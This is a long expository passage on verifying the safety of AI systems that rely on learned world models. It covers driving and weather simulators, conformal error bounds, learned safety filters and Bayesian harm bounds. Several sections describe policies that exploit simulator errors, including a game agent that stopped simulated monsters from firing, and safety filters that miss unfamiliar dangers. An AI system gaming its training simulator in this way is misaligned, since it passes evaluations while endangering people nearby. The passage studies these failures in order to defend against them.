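In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, then gave it 50 positions of a planet and had it generate the next 50. The first errors were small, but they grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this, because it trained the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

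### Street scenes on demand

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move through. The company had only demonstrated two earlier versions, but it released this one to subscribers in the United States on January 29, 2026. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, tried it on a 1930s photograph of migrant workers. A user could move past the photograph's edges into surroundings that looked like part of the same scene, but the network had made them all up.

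In February, Waymo (2026) announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3. Because Genie was trained on a very large collection of videos, the simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's own cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. After further training, it generates both video and lidar, the laser distance measurements that the cars also rely on. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or make the car act differently than it did in a recorded drive.

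The last of these is especially useful for safety, since it lets engineers ask whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images produce distorted images when the car strays too far from its original route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. A learned simulator generates the missing views.

It is much harder to establish whether Waymo's simulator correctly fills in conditions missing from the company's driving record. One of Waymo's examples of such a condition is light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Videos contain plenty of information about how snow looks, but less about how far a particular car slides on it when braking. Waymo published no figures with the announcement on how closely simulated drives match real ones, though it acknowledged that keeping quality stable gets harder as a simulation gets longer.

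According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), it can also be unclear whether a video model shows an apple falling because of the physics of the scene or because the prompt mentioned a falling apple. An engineer who asks for "a car stopping just in time on ice" may get that video whether or not the car could have stopped in time.

Waymo's software drives billions of miles in simulation. By the 3/*N* rule, three billion simulated miles without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a billion miles, which no real fleet could show in a reasonable time. But that bound would apply only to failures in the simulator. In the notation of the formal definition, the set *W*(*s*, *a*) for a learned simulator contains a single distribution, so the verifier has no alternatives to search for the worst case. Running the simulator more often doesn't show whether that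 distribution is right.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network that has learned the laws behind its predictions should also cope with new situations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary motion well has learned the law behind it, which is already known. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. To turn positions into symbols the network could process, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide.

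The network predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. Its *R*², the share of the variation in the true positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network whose predictions already rested on something like this law should have needed only a few examples. Instead, its forces were poor even for our own solar system.

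Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers to analyze the forces the network predicted. For five different samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. These formulas describe the network's outputs and need not appear inside it. The search method itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

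They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to output the position of every piece, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the same moves as the true boards. The networks had kept roughly what they needed to predict the next move. A safety specification may depend on other information, such as the worker behind the shelf.

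Liu and colleagues investigated why the orbit network had failed. One cause was that the network started with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins and never fully learned which bins were close together, so it had no reliable way to calculate distance. The researchers replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added the noise described earlier, which improved the predictions. Even so, the network's internal numbers matched the dimensions of an ellipse better than they matched forces, so what it had learned was closer to Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Isaac Newton's explanation of them.

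The researchers then limited the network's input to the last two positions. Newton's law needs no more than that, because over a short time step Δ*t* a planet's next position **r** is approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − (Δ*t*)² *GM* **r**ₜ / |**r**ₜ|³

where *M* is the mass of the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, but enough to calculate the next step from the force. With this limit, a simple formula could read the force from the network's internal numbers with an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 when the network received 100 positions.

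So a network can learn something very like a physical law, given the right constraint. But the version with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one further from Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would do better in truly new situations. For example, if a second star passes close by, an ellipse no longer describes the orbit, but the law of gravity still applies. The researchers knew which constraint to impose because physicists had already discovered the law, and nobody has a comparable equation for warehouse workers.

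### Moving balls outside the training range

Predicting video is harder than predicting coordinates because the network must also find the objects. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simple animations of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. They gave each generator three frames, had it produce the rest, and measured the speed of the balls in the generated frames.

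When the ball moved at constant speed, and its speed and size were within the training range, the largest generator tested on all three tasks had an average velocity error of 0.012. This was close to perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized generator was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

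The generators seemed to be copying the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a generator might show a slow ball suddenly reversing direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, it might turn a red square into a ball, as if colour mattered more than shape.

More varied training data greatly improved predictions for new combinations of familiar objects. In a second set of animations, each scene combined four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing. As they raised the number of training combinations from 6 to 60, and the number of videos from 600,000 to 6 million, the share of test videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67 per cent to 10 per cent. This is encouraging for a driving simulator, because many dangerous scenes combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways,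 but it doesn't show that a simulator can handle a car faster than any in its training data.

These generators were tiny by present standards, and commercial ones train on far more varied video, but physical errors have persisted. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes current video generators as capturing patterns that usually accompany physical behaviour, without enforcing physical laws. In November, O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, were still trying to correct "significant physical errors" in generated video. They had a language model reason about the physics and guide the production of a few key images, and used the video generator only to fill in the frames between them. This gave the best results so far on two tests of physical plausibility, but a plausible video can still show a car stopping a metre too early.

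### Learned and physics-based weather forecasts

Weather forecasting offers the fullest comparison between learned and physics-based models, because both forecast the same atmosphere every day and anyone can check the results. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model trains on decades of past weather to predict several hours ahead, then forecasts further by using each prediction as the input for the next. Once trained, it can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

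Most learned weather models depend partly on physics-based ones. They usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and most also take their starting conditions from a physics-based system. Weather forecasting is also an easier test for learned models than many safety problems would be, because nobody is choosing actions to exploit errors in the forecast.

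Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land outside the Antarctic in 2020, the learned models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly every forecast range, and two of the three predicted temperature better at most ranges. But HRES was more accurate at almost every range for local heat, cold and wind records, meaning values beyond anything in the training data for the same place and month. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

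The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the record, as though the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. The models also tended to err on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in Zhang's study produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so their best output is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of 35 degrees tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of a record 41. The average is 35.6, so a model that predicts it correctly will miss the record whenever it happens. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may include the record.

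Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are collections of forecasts (here 50 or more) that represent the range of possible weather. They tested two learned ensembles on land temperatures in 2022 against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The first two columns of figures show how much lower each one's forecast error was than the raw ensemble's three days ahead. The last column shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, up to five days ahead.

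| Ensemble | Error reduction, all temperatures | Error reduction, whether a record occurs | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | – | – | 39–45% |

The learned ensembles also beat the raw physics-based one against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Half of the station records were hotter than every learned forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. If a verifier treated either ensemble as a complete list of possible outcomes, its model would be unsound. Forecasters do not intend ensembles to be complete, since even a perfect sample of 50 outcomes will miss some rare ones.

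This reply weakens the claim that physics-based models are generally better at extremes, but it covers one year and one variable. The ranking also depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022 and had only 317,268 in common. The point about averages also doesn't fully explain Zhang's results. A forecast for tomorrow has little uncertainty, so the average should be close to any single likely outcome, yet HRES had its largest advantage at short range.

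An experiment on tropical cyclones avoids the dispute because it compares versions of the same learned model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. (A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.) For another set, they removed every sample with very low air pressure in the tropics, which took out storms of roughly Category 3 and above. They then tested both sets on 20 Category 5 storms.

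Both sets of models forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The models trained on all the data also forecast the strongest storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, while the models trained without strong storms failed on them. When Hurricane Lee was about to intensify in 2023, all 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong storms showed it weakening at first, and nothing in the forecasts indicated an error. A control set of models, trained with the same amount of data removed at random, did fine, so having less data did not cause the failure.

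When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the models could still partly forecast them there, apparently by drawing on storms elsewhere. This may reconcile much of the evidence. A temperature that breaks London's record is ordinary in Madrid, so a learned model's training data contains plenty of similar weather. It contains nothing comparable for a storm stronger than any in the data, from any part of the world. But the experiment used one fairly old model, and nobody has repeated it with the newest ensembles.

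The study also included a test of physics. In a real cyclone, away from the ground, the inward push of air pressure balances two outward forces that come from the storm's rotation and the earth's:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *V* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *g* is gravity and *f* measures the effect of the earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this balance, even when the models had trained on strong storms and predicted their intensity fairly well.

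Newer learned ensembles have become better at forecasting cyclones, but more so for position than for wind strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent on average. An engineer deciding whether a crane will stay up might therefore prefer the physics-based forecast, even if the learned one might be more useful to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

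Combining the two approaches is an obvious next step. The corrected ensemble in the table is a simple case, in which a statistical formula adjusts the output of a physical model. It misses about as few records as the learned ensembles do. NeuralGCM goes further by joining a solver for large-scale air movement to neural networks for smaller processes. It does not forecast temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main comparison. Hassanzadeh would pair learned models with physics-based simulations in a feedback loop, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Zhang's group also suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data, one of several proposals listed by the press office of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). The learned model would then also learn any errors the physical simulation makes about storms nobody has seen.

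### Why a policy finds the simulator's errors

A cart's policy determines which situations the cart gets into, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. If engineers choose a policy because it does well in a simulator, they are also selecting for simulator errors that make the policy look better than it is.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes through the warehouse, each of which would pass 20 centimetres from the nearest person. The simulator's estimates of that distance are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The largest overestimate among 1,000 routes is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, so the route that looks safest will appear to pass about 52 centimetres from anyone. With a million routes, that distance rises to about 69 centimetres, because the largest overestimate tends to grow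 with the number of routes compared, even though the simulator is just as accurate.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* gave a well-known early demonstration of such a failure. They trained a simulator on a video game in which the player survives by dodging fireballs that monsters throw across a room, then trained a policy entirely inside the simulator. The policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. In one version, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulator, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 averaged by choosing moves at random.

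They made the simulator's outcomes more random so that the policy could not depend on a precise flaw. With the best setting, the policy survived for 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. They found that setting by testing policies in the real game, where being hit by a fireball harms no one, but the same method could injure people if the policies controlled carts near them.

Another common defence makes the policy avoid situations in which the simulator is uncertain. Engineers train several networks, measure how much their predictions disagree, and subtract a penalty:

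adjusted score = predicted score − κ × disagreement

where κ sets the size of the penalty. This works if the networks disagree wherever they are wrong. Hurricane Lee shows how it can fail, since the 255 mistaken forecasts came from five separately trained networks that had all missed the same kind of storm. *Towards Safe World Models* also lists shorter rollouts and restrictions on the system's actions among the available defences. Both limit the damage without requiring the simulator to detect its own errors.

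Some researchers search for extreme predictions on purpose. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched by computer for small changes to the starting conditions that would send it into the east coast of the United States. The resulting storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners could use such a simulated storm, but they would first need evidence from outside the model that the atmosphere could produce it.

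Few researchers have traced an error from a simulator's prediction to real harm. *Towards Safe World Models*, which draws on 163 works published up to September 2026, lists the scarcity of such studies as one of the main limits on its evidence.

Ammann's advice to keep the verifier's model separate from the AI system applies to simulators too. Waymo describes its simulator both as a way to prepare its software for rare events and as a safety benchmark. If engineers train and test a policy in the same simulator, a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator will pass the test because of that flaw. Testing in a second simulator, trained on different data, would reveal some of these cases, and real driving would reveal more. Statistical bounds on the simulator's error are harder to apply here, because they usually hold only if future situations resemble the tested ones, and a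 new policy can lead the car into different ones.

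## Putting error bounds on learned models

Engineers can't tell how accurate a learned simulator is by reading its weights, but they can compare its predictions with what happened and use the differences to set a margin of error. A verifier can then check every outcome within that margin instead of only the predicted one. The proof is only as strong as the reason for expecting future errors to stay within the margin. That reason may come from statistics, an assumption about how smoothly the environment behaves, or a physical equation.

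### Margins from ranked errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding a model's error without examining how the model works. Suppose the cart's simulator predicts how far the cart will roll after braking. Engineers set aside 99 braking tests that were not used in training and record how far each real distance exceeded the prediction. If the cart then brakes once more in a test of the same kind, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest. The engineers can therefore add the largest of the 99 recorded errors to the new prediction, and the cart will have at most a 1 per cent chance of rolling further than the total.

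More generally, for *n* tests and an acceptable failure chance *α*, the margin is the error in place *k* when the engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest, where

*k* = ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 tests and an *α* of 5 per cent, *k* is 95, so the engineers can ignore the four largest errors. But *k* cannot be greater than *n*, because there is no recorded error beyond the largest. This requires

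*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1

A failure chance of one in a million therefore takes 999,999 tests.

The method works for any network and any pattern of errors, and a worse simulator gets a wider margin. However, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that the bound is an average over all the sets of tests that the engineers might have collected. A lucky set may contain no large errors. With the largest of 99 errors as the margin, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the true failure rate is above 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance (0.97⁹⁹) that it is above 3 per cent. The second result is the 3/*N* bound again. Conformal prediction needs a third as many tests as that bound because its guarantee is weaker.

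### When a policy picks the cases

The ranking relies on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this assumption. Moving from a dry floor to a wet one breaks it, and a policy can also break it, even if the floor stays the same.

In the earlier example, a planner chooses among 1,000 equally safe routes using a simulator whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A margin of 23 centimetres covers the overestimate on 99 per cent of routes picked at random. But the planner picks the route with the largest overestimate, and the chance that the largest of 1,000 errors exceeds the margin is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent.

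Engineers could calibrate on routes that the planner picked. That would make the bound valid for this planner in this warehouse, but they would have to repeat the tests after every change to the planner, including changes they make because of the new margin.

### A finite model with probability intervals

Other methods estimate how the uncertainty varies from place to place. Gaussian process regression predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements of it and gives a wider error band where measurements are sparse. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, used it to build a model that existing verification software can check. Their unknown function *f* takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. The method has five steps:

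1. For every state *x*, the regression calculates an estimate *μ*(*x*) of the next state and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*).
2. A theorem turns the uncertainty into a bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, |*μ*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *βσ*(*x*) at every *x* at once, where *β* depends on *δ*, the noise, the amount of data and the smoothness of *f*.
3. The program divides the range of states into cells. For each cell, it calculates the area where the estimate says the system will land and the largest error to allow for.
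4. For each pair of cells, it calculates a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving from the first to the second. If the landing area fits inside the second cell with room for the error, the lower limit is the probability that the error bound holds. If the area misses the cell by more than the error, the upper limit is the probability that the bound fails. If the area straddles the cell's edge, the interval runs from 0 to 1.
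5. A verifier works backwards from the goal, choosing the worst probabilities that the intervals allow at every step.

The result matches the formal definition of a world model, since each choice of probabilities within the intervals is one member of the set *W*(*s*, *a*). The verifier sorts the starting cells into those that certainly meet the specification, those that certainly do not, and those it cannot decide. More data and smaller cells shrink the undecided group. Verifying over a longer period tends to enlarge it, because worst cases compound as they did over the cart's thousand crossings.

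The bound in step 2 depends on a number *B*, which limits how irregular *f* can be. Without such a limit, *f* could take any value between two measurements. A cart's stopping distance on a dry floor changes smoothly with its speed, but its motion changes abruptly when a wheel hits a kerb or the edge of an oil patch. Jackson and colleagues give a formula for *B* based on the largest value *f* can take. The formula cannot hold in general, because a function that stays between −1 and 1 can oscillate arbitrarily fast, which makes the measure of irregularity arbitrarily large. *B* is therefore an assumption that someone who knows the system has to justify.

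The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. In their largest example, Jackson and colleagues divided each of the state's two quantities into 128 intervals, which gave 16,384 cells. The computation took 91.2 hours on an eight-core computer, mostly for step 3, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. At the same resolution, a cart with a position on the floor, a heading and a speed would need 128⁴ cells, or about 268 million, and roughly 170 years on the same computer. Adding one pedestrian with a position and a velocity would bring the total to 128⁸ cells, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

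### Safety filters inside a learned state

A learned simulator's internal state can contain hundreds of numbers. In one car simulation by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, it contained 544, so splitting each into just two intervals would give more than 10¹⁶³ cells. They therefore trained another network to approximate the verifier's answer. Its output is a safety value *V* for each internal state *z*, which should satisfy

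*V*(*z*) = min { *ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z′*) }

Here *ℓ*(*z*) comes from a classifier trained on labelled images, and is negative if a failure has already happened. The maximum is over the available actions, and *z′* is the state the simulator predicts after each one. *V* is therefore negative if failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet.

A safety filter uses *V* to check each action before the robot performs it. If the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

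Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, because they could calculate the exact answer for comparison. They started the car from 250 positions where a perfect driver could have stayed safe. The learned safety policy, which received only images and the car's heading, succeeded from 240 of them, and a similar policy that received the car's true position succeeded from 246.

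Nakamura and colleagues then had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles, using a policy they had deliberately trained on bad grasps. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and only one sweet fell in three of those four runs. The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, since the simulator, the classifier and the approximation of *V* can all be wrong.

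A safety filter that relies on a learned model approves dangerous actions if the model predicts harmless results. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that entered a forbidden area missing from the training data. The learned model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. Their filter also counts a state as a failure if several networks disagree strongly about how the system got there. They used conformal prediction to set how much disagreement to allow, and treated each whole recording as one calibration case because successive moments within a recording depend on each other and so are not exchangeable.

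They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 per cent of runs with no filter, 30 per cent with the earlier filter and 20 per cent with the new one. But the new filter intervened 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the earlier one, and 8 per cent of its runs ended with the task unfinished, compared with 1 per cent.

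The statistical guarantee from Seo and colleagues limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations. It does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation, because they had, by definition, no examples of those to calibrate on.

Such misses happen. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as usual. The networks went on agreeing until the car crashed, much as separately trained weather models had all been wrong about Hurricane Lee. Cao and Bansal's own filter instead compares the internal state that the simulator predicted with the one inferred from the latest camera image. It then searches all the states within a margin of the next prediction for the lowest value of *V*. The margin depends on a target miss rate *α*ₜ, which the filter updates at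 each step:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *λ*(*α* − *m*ₜ)

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *λ* sets the speed of adjustment, and *m*ₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers *α*ₜ, which widens later margins, and a series of successes narrows them. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches *α* even if the cases are not exchangeable. But the rule does not control when the misses occur, so they could all come in the last second before a collision.

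Cao and Bansal also capped the margin, because a very wide one would include states that cannot occur. Their guarantee for the capped version does require exchangeable runs. With the settings from their robot experiments, the guarantee is that in at least 75 per cent of runs, the error will exceed the margin in no more than 45 per cent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. They note that the guarantee may fail if the calibration runs contain none of the filter's own recovery actions.

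The filter worked much better than that guarantee suggests. In 480 runs, a robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of three others. But Cao and Bansal describe it as reactive, because it has to observe an error before it can respond.

### What an average bound can hide

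Mootz and colleagues found that a filter could meet its statistical bound and still miss one particular danger. They simulated a ball that had to roll through a maze with a block at a random position. An action was a hazard if it made the ball touch a wall or the block. Each filter gave every proposed action a danger score and rejected those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 hazards they had set aside, so that a new hazard would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting past the filter.

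The experiment compared filters that read three different internal states. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals but often hit something on the way to the others.

| Internal state the filter reads | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| The planner's type, with safety labels added in training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
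| From a separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2 per cent bound, allowing for sampling error. But the planner's internal state no longer represented the block, even though the camera showed it. The researchers tested the first filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which determined whether an action was safe. The filter made the same decision about both scenes in every pair, and was therefore wrong about one of them. These mistakes barely affected the average because most hazards involved walls.

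With a stricter bound, the filters would have missed fewer unsafe actions but refused more safe ones. At a level of 0.2 per cent, the first filter refused 67 per cent of safe actions. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated on random actions, and they leave extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) builds the error bound into planning. The method surrounds each planned path with a tube of internal states that the robot might reach, given the calibrated error, and keeps the whole tube away from states that a classifier labels unsafe. The paper proves that the robot's internal state will stay inside the tube with a stated probability, and it reports tests on a real robot handling rope. The method also keeps plans close to the training data, which makes the calibration more relevant. But if the internal state no longer represents the block,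 the tube cannot show whether the robot will hit it.

### Bounds from known equations

Engineers who simulate heat and airflow had a related problem decades ago. Their full simulations were too slow to control a machine, so they built reduced-order models, which keep only a few dominant patterns. For the temperature *T* at position *x* and time *t*, such a model might be

*T*(*x*, *t*) ≈ *c*₁(*t*)*φ*₁(*x*) + *c*₂(*t*)*φ*₂(*x*) + … + *c*ₘ(*t*)*φ*ₘ(*x*)

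where each *φ* is a fixed pattern across the room and each *c* is its changing strength. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that these were world models in all but name, and that they had something learned simulators still lack, a bound on each prediction's error before anyone acts on it.

A simple case shows where such a bound can come from. Suppose the true solution *u* satisfies a known equation *Au* = *b*, and the reduced model gives an approximation *û*. Engineers put *û* into the equation and calculate what is left over, *r* = *b* − *Aû*. Then

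‖*u* − *û*‖ ≤ ‖*r*‖ / *s*

where *s* is the smallest factor by which *A* stretches any vector. If *r* has length 0.6 and *s* is 2, the error is at most 0.3. This needs no test cases and no exchangeability, and it holds for a cooling setting that nobody has tried before. It does need *A* to be the right equation, so it works only where people already know one.

Ghosh's main example is a data-centre cooling system from the early 2010s. Its model is closer to a learned model because engineers derived its patterns from temperatures measured at about 100 points. Ten or fewer numbers were enough to describe the whole room. For cooling settings and heat loads within the measured range, the error bound was a few per cent. Outside that range it rose to about 10 per cent, with larger errors in some places, and the engineers could calculate in advance that predictions would become unreliable after some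 tens of seconds. The system cut the energy used for cooling by tens of per cent.

These results come from one building, and the model used constants engineers measured there, so another building would have needed new measurements. Fixed patterns also describe moving things poorly. A pocket of hot air drifting across a room needs a different pattern for almost every position. In studies of turbulence, the patterns sometimes changed when engineers acted on the flow, which is much the same problem as when a policy changes the cases it is applied to.

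Ghosh would use a learned model to propose actions and a reduced-order model with a proven error bound to reject unsafe ones. This looks practical for the cabinet of electronics, because a few equations describe how it heats up.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes an AI system that learns a world model and keeps measuring how far the model departs from the real environment. Existing methods for estimating this difference tend to give loose bounds and to assume that the data will not change as the policy does. The proposed system would update the estimate during use and give it to the verifier, which could then shorten plans or forbid some actions wherever the model was unreliable. The system would adopt a new policy only if it improved on the current one under every model consistent with the data so far.

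Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, because the training data contained no forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. It leaves open how to certify such a route, since nobody can measure a model's error in a place with no data. To certify the shortcut, someone has to collect data there or already know when forklifts use it.

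## Causal models that people can inspect

Nobody can measure a model's error on a shortcut the cart has never taken, but an engineer can still use a causal theory to predict what will happen there. If forklifts go wherever pallets are waiting, and pallets are waiting at the end of the shortcut, the engineer can expect forklifts in the shortcut before anyone has recorded one there. A level 2 world model is a machine-learned probability distribution over many such theories. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model, which is usually a program they can read.

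### Theories that fit the same data

Suppose the cart has braked successfully 50 times, always with a load below 200 kilograms, and a manager now wants it to carry 300. Engineers have three theories about the brakes. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight each theory *T* had before the data by the probability the theory gave to the data *D*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*P*(*T* | *D*) = *P*(*T*) *P*(*D* | *T*) / Σ *P*(*T′*) *P*(*D* | *T′*)

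where the sum runs over all the theories.

| Theory | Weight before | Probability of 50 good stops | Weight after | Chance of brake failure with 300 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes work at any load | 60% | 1 | 85.5% | 0 |
| The brakes slip above 200 kg | 10% | 1 | 14.3% | 50% |
| The brakes fail one stop in ten at any load | 30% | 0.005 | 0.2% | 10% |

The record of 50 good stops almost rules out the theory that the brakes fail one stop in ten. But "work at any load" and "slip above 200 kg" both predicted those stops with certainty, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at six to one however many light loads the cart carries. For the heavy load, the first theory predicts that the brakes will work and the second predicts that they will slip.

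Engineers who kept only the most probable theory would expect no risk. Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 7 per cent, although the true figure is almost certainly either zero or 50. The engineers can also use the disagreement between the theories to choose a test. Ten good stops with a heavy load in an empty aisle would reduce the probability of "slip above 200 kg" to less than 0.02 per cent, because the chance of that result under that theory is only 1 in 1,024.

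Nobody can do this calculation exactly when there are too many theories to list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose theories in proportion to their weights, or keeping a sample of candidate programs and reweighting them as data arrive. Both methods converge on the right answer only as computing power grows.

### A bound on harm under the true theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a way to put an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but the others may outvote that member. If the committee instead adopts its most pessimistic member's forecast, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than that forecast.

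Real theories are not equally plausible, so their first rule considers both how plausible a theory is and how likely it makes harm. If *h*(*T*) is the probability of harm that theory *T* gives to a proposed action, the rule picks the theory with the largest *P*(*T* | *D*) × *h*(*T*) and uses that theory's *h* as the estimate. In the brake example, it picks "slip above 200 kg", so the estimate is 50 per cent.

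They proved that with enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. With that much data, the true theory *T*\* has the largest weight. If the rule picks some other theory *T*, then *P*(*T* | *D*) *h*(*T*) is at least *P*(*T*\* | *D*) *h*(*T*\*). Since *T* has the smaller weight, *h*(*T*) must be at least *h*(*T*\*).

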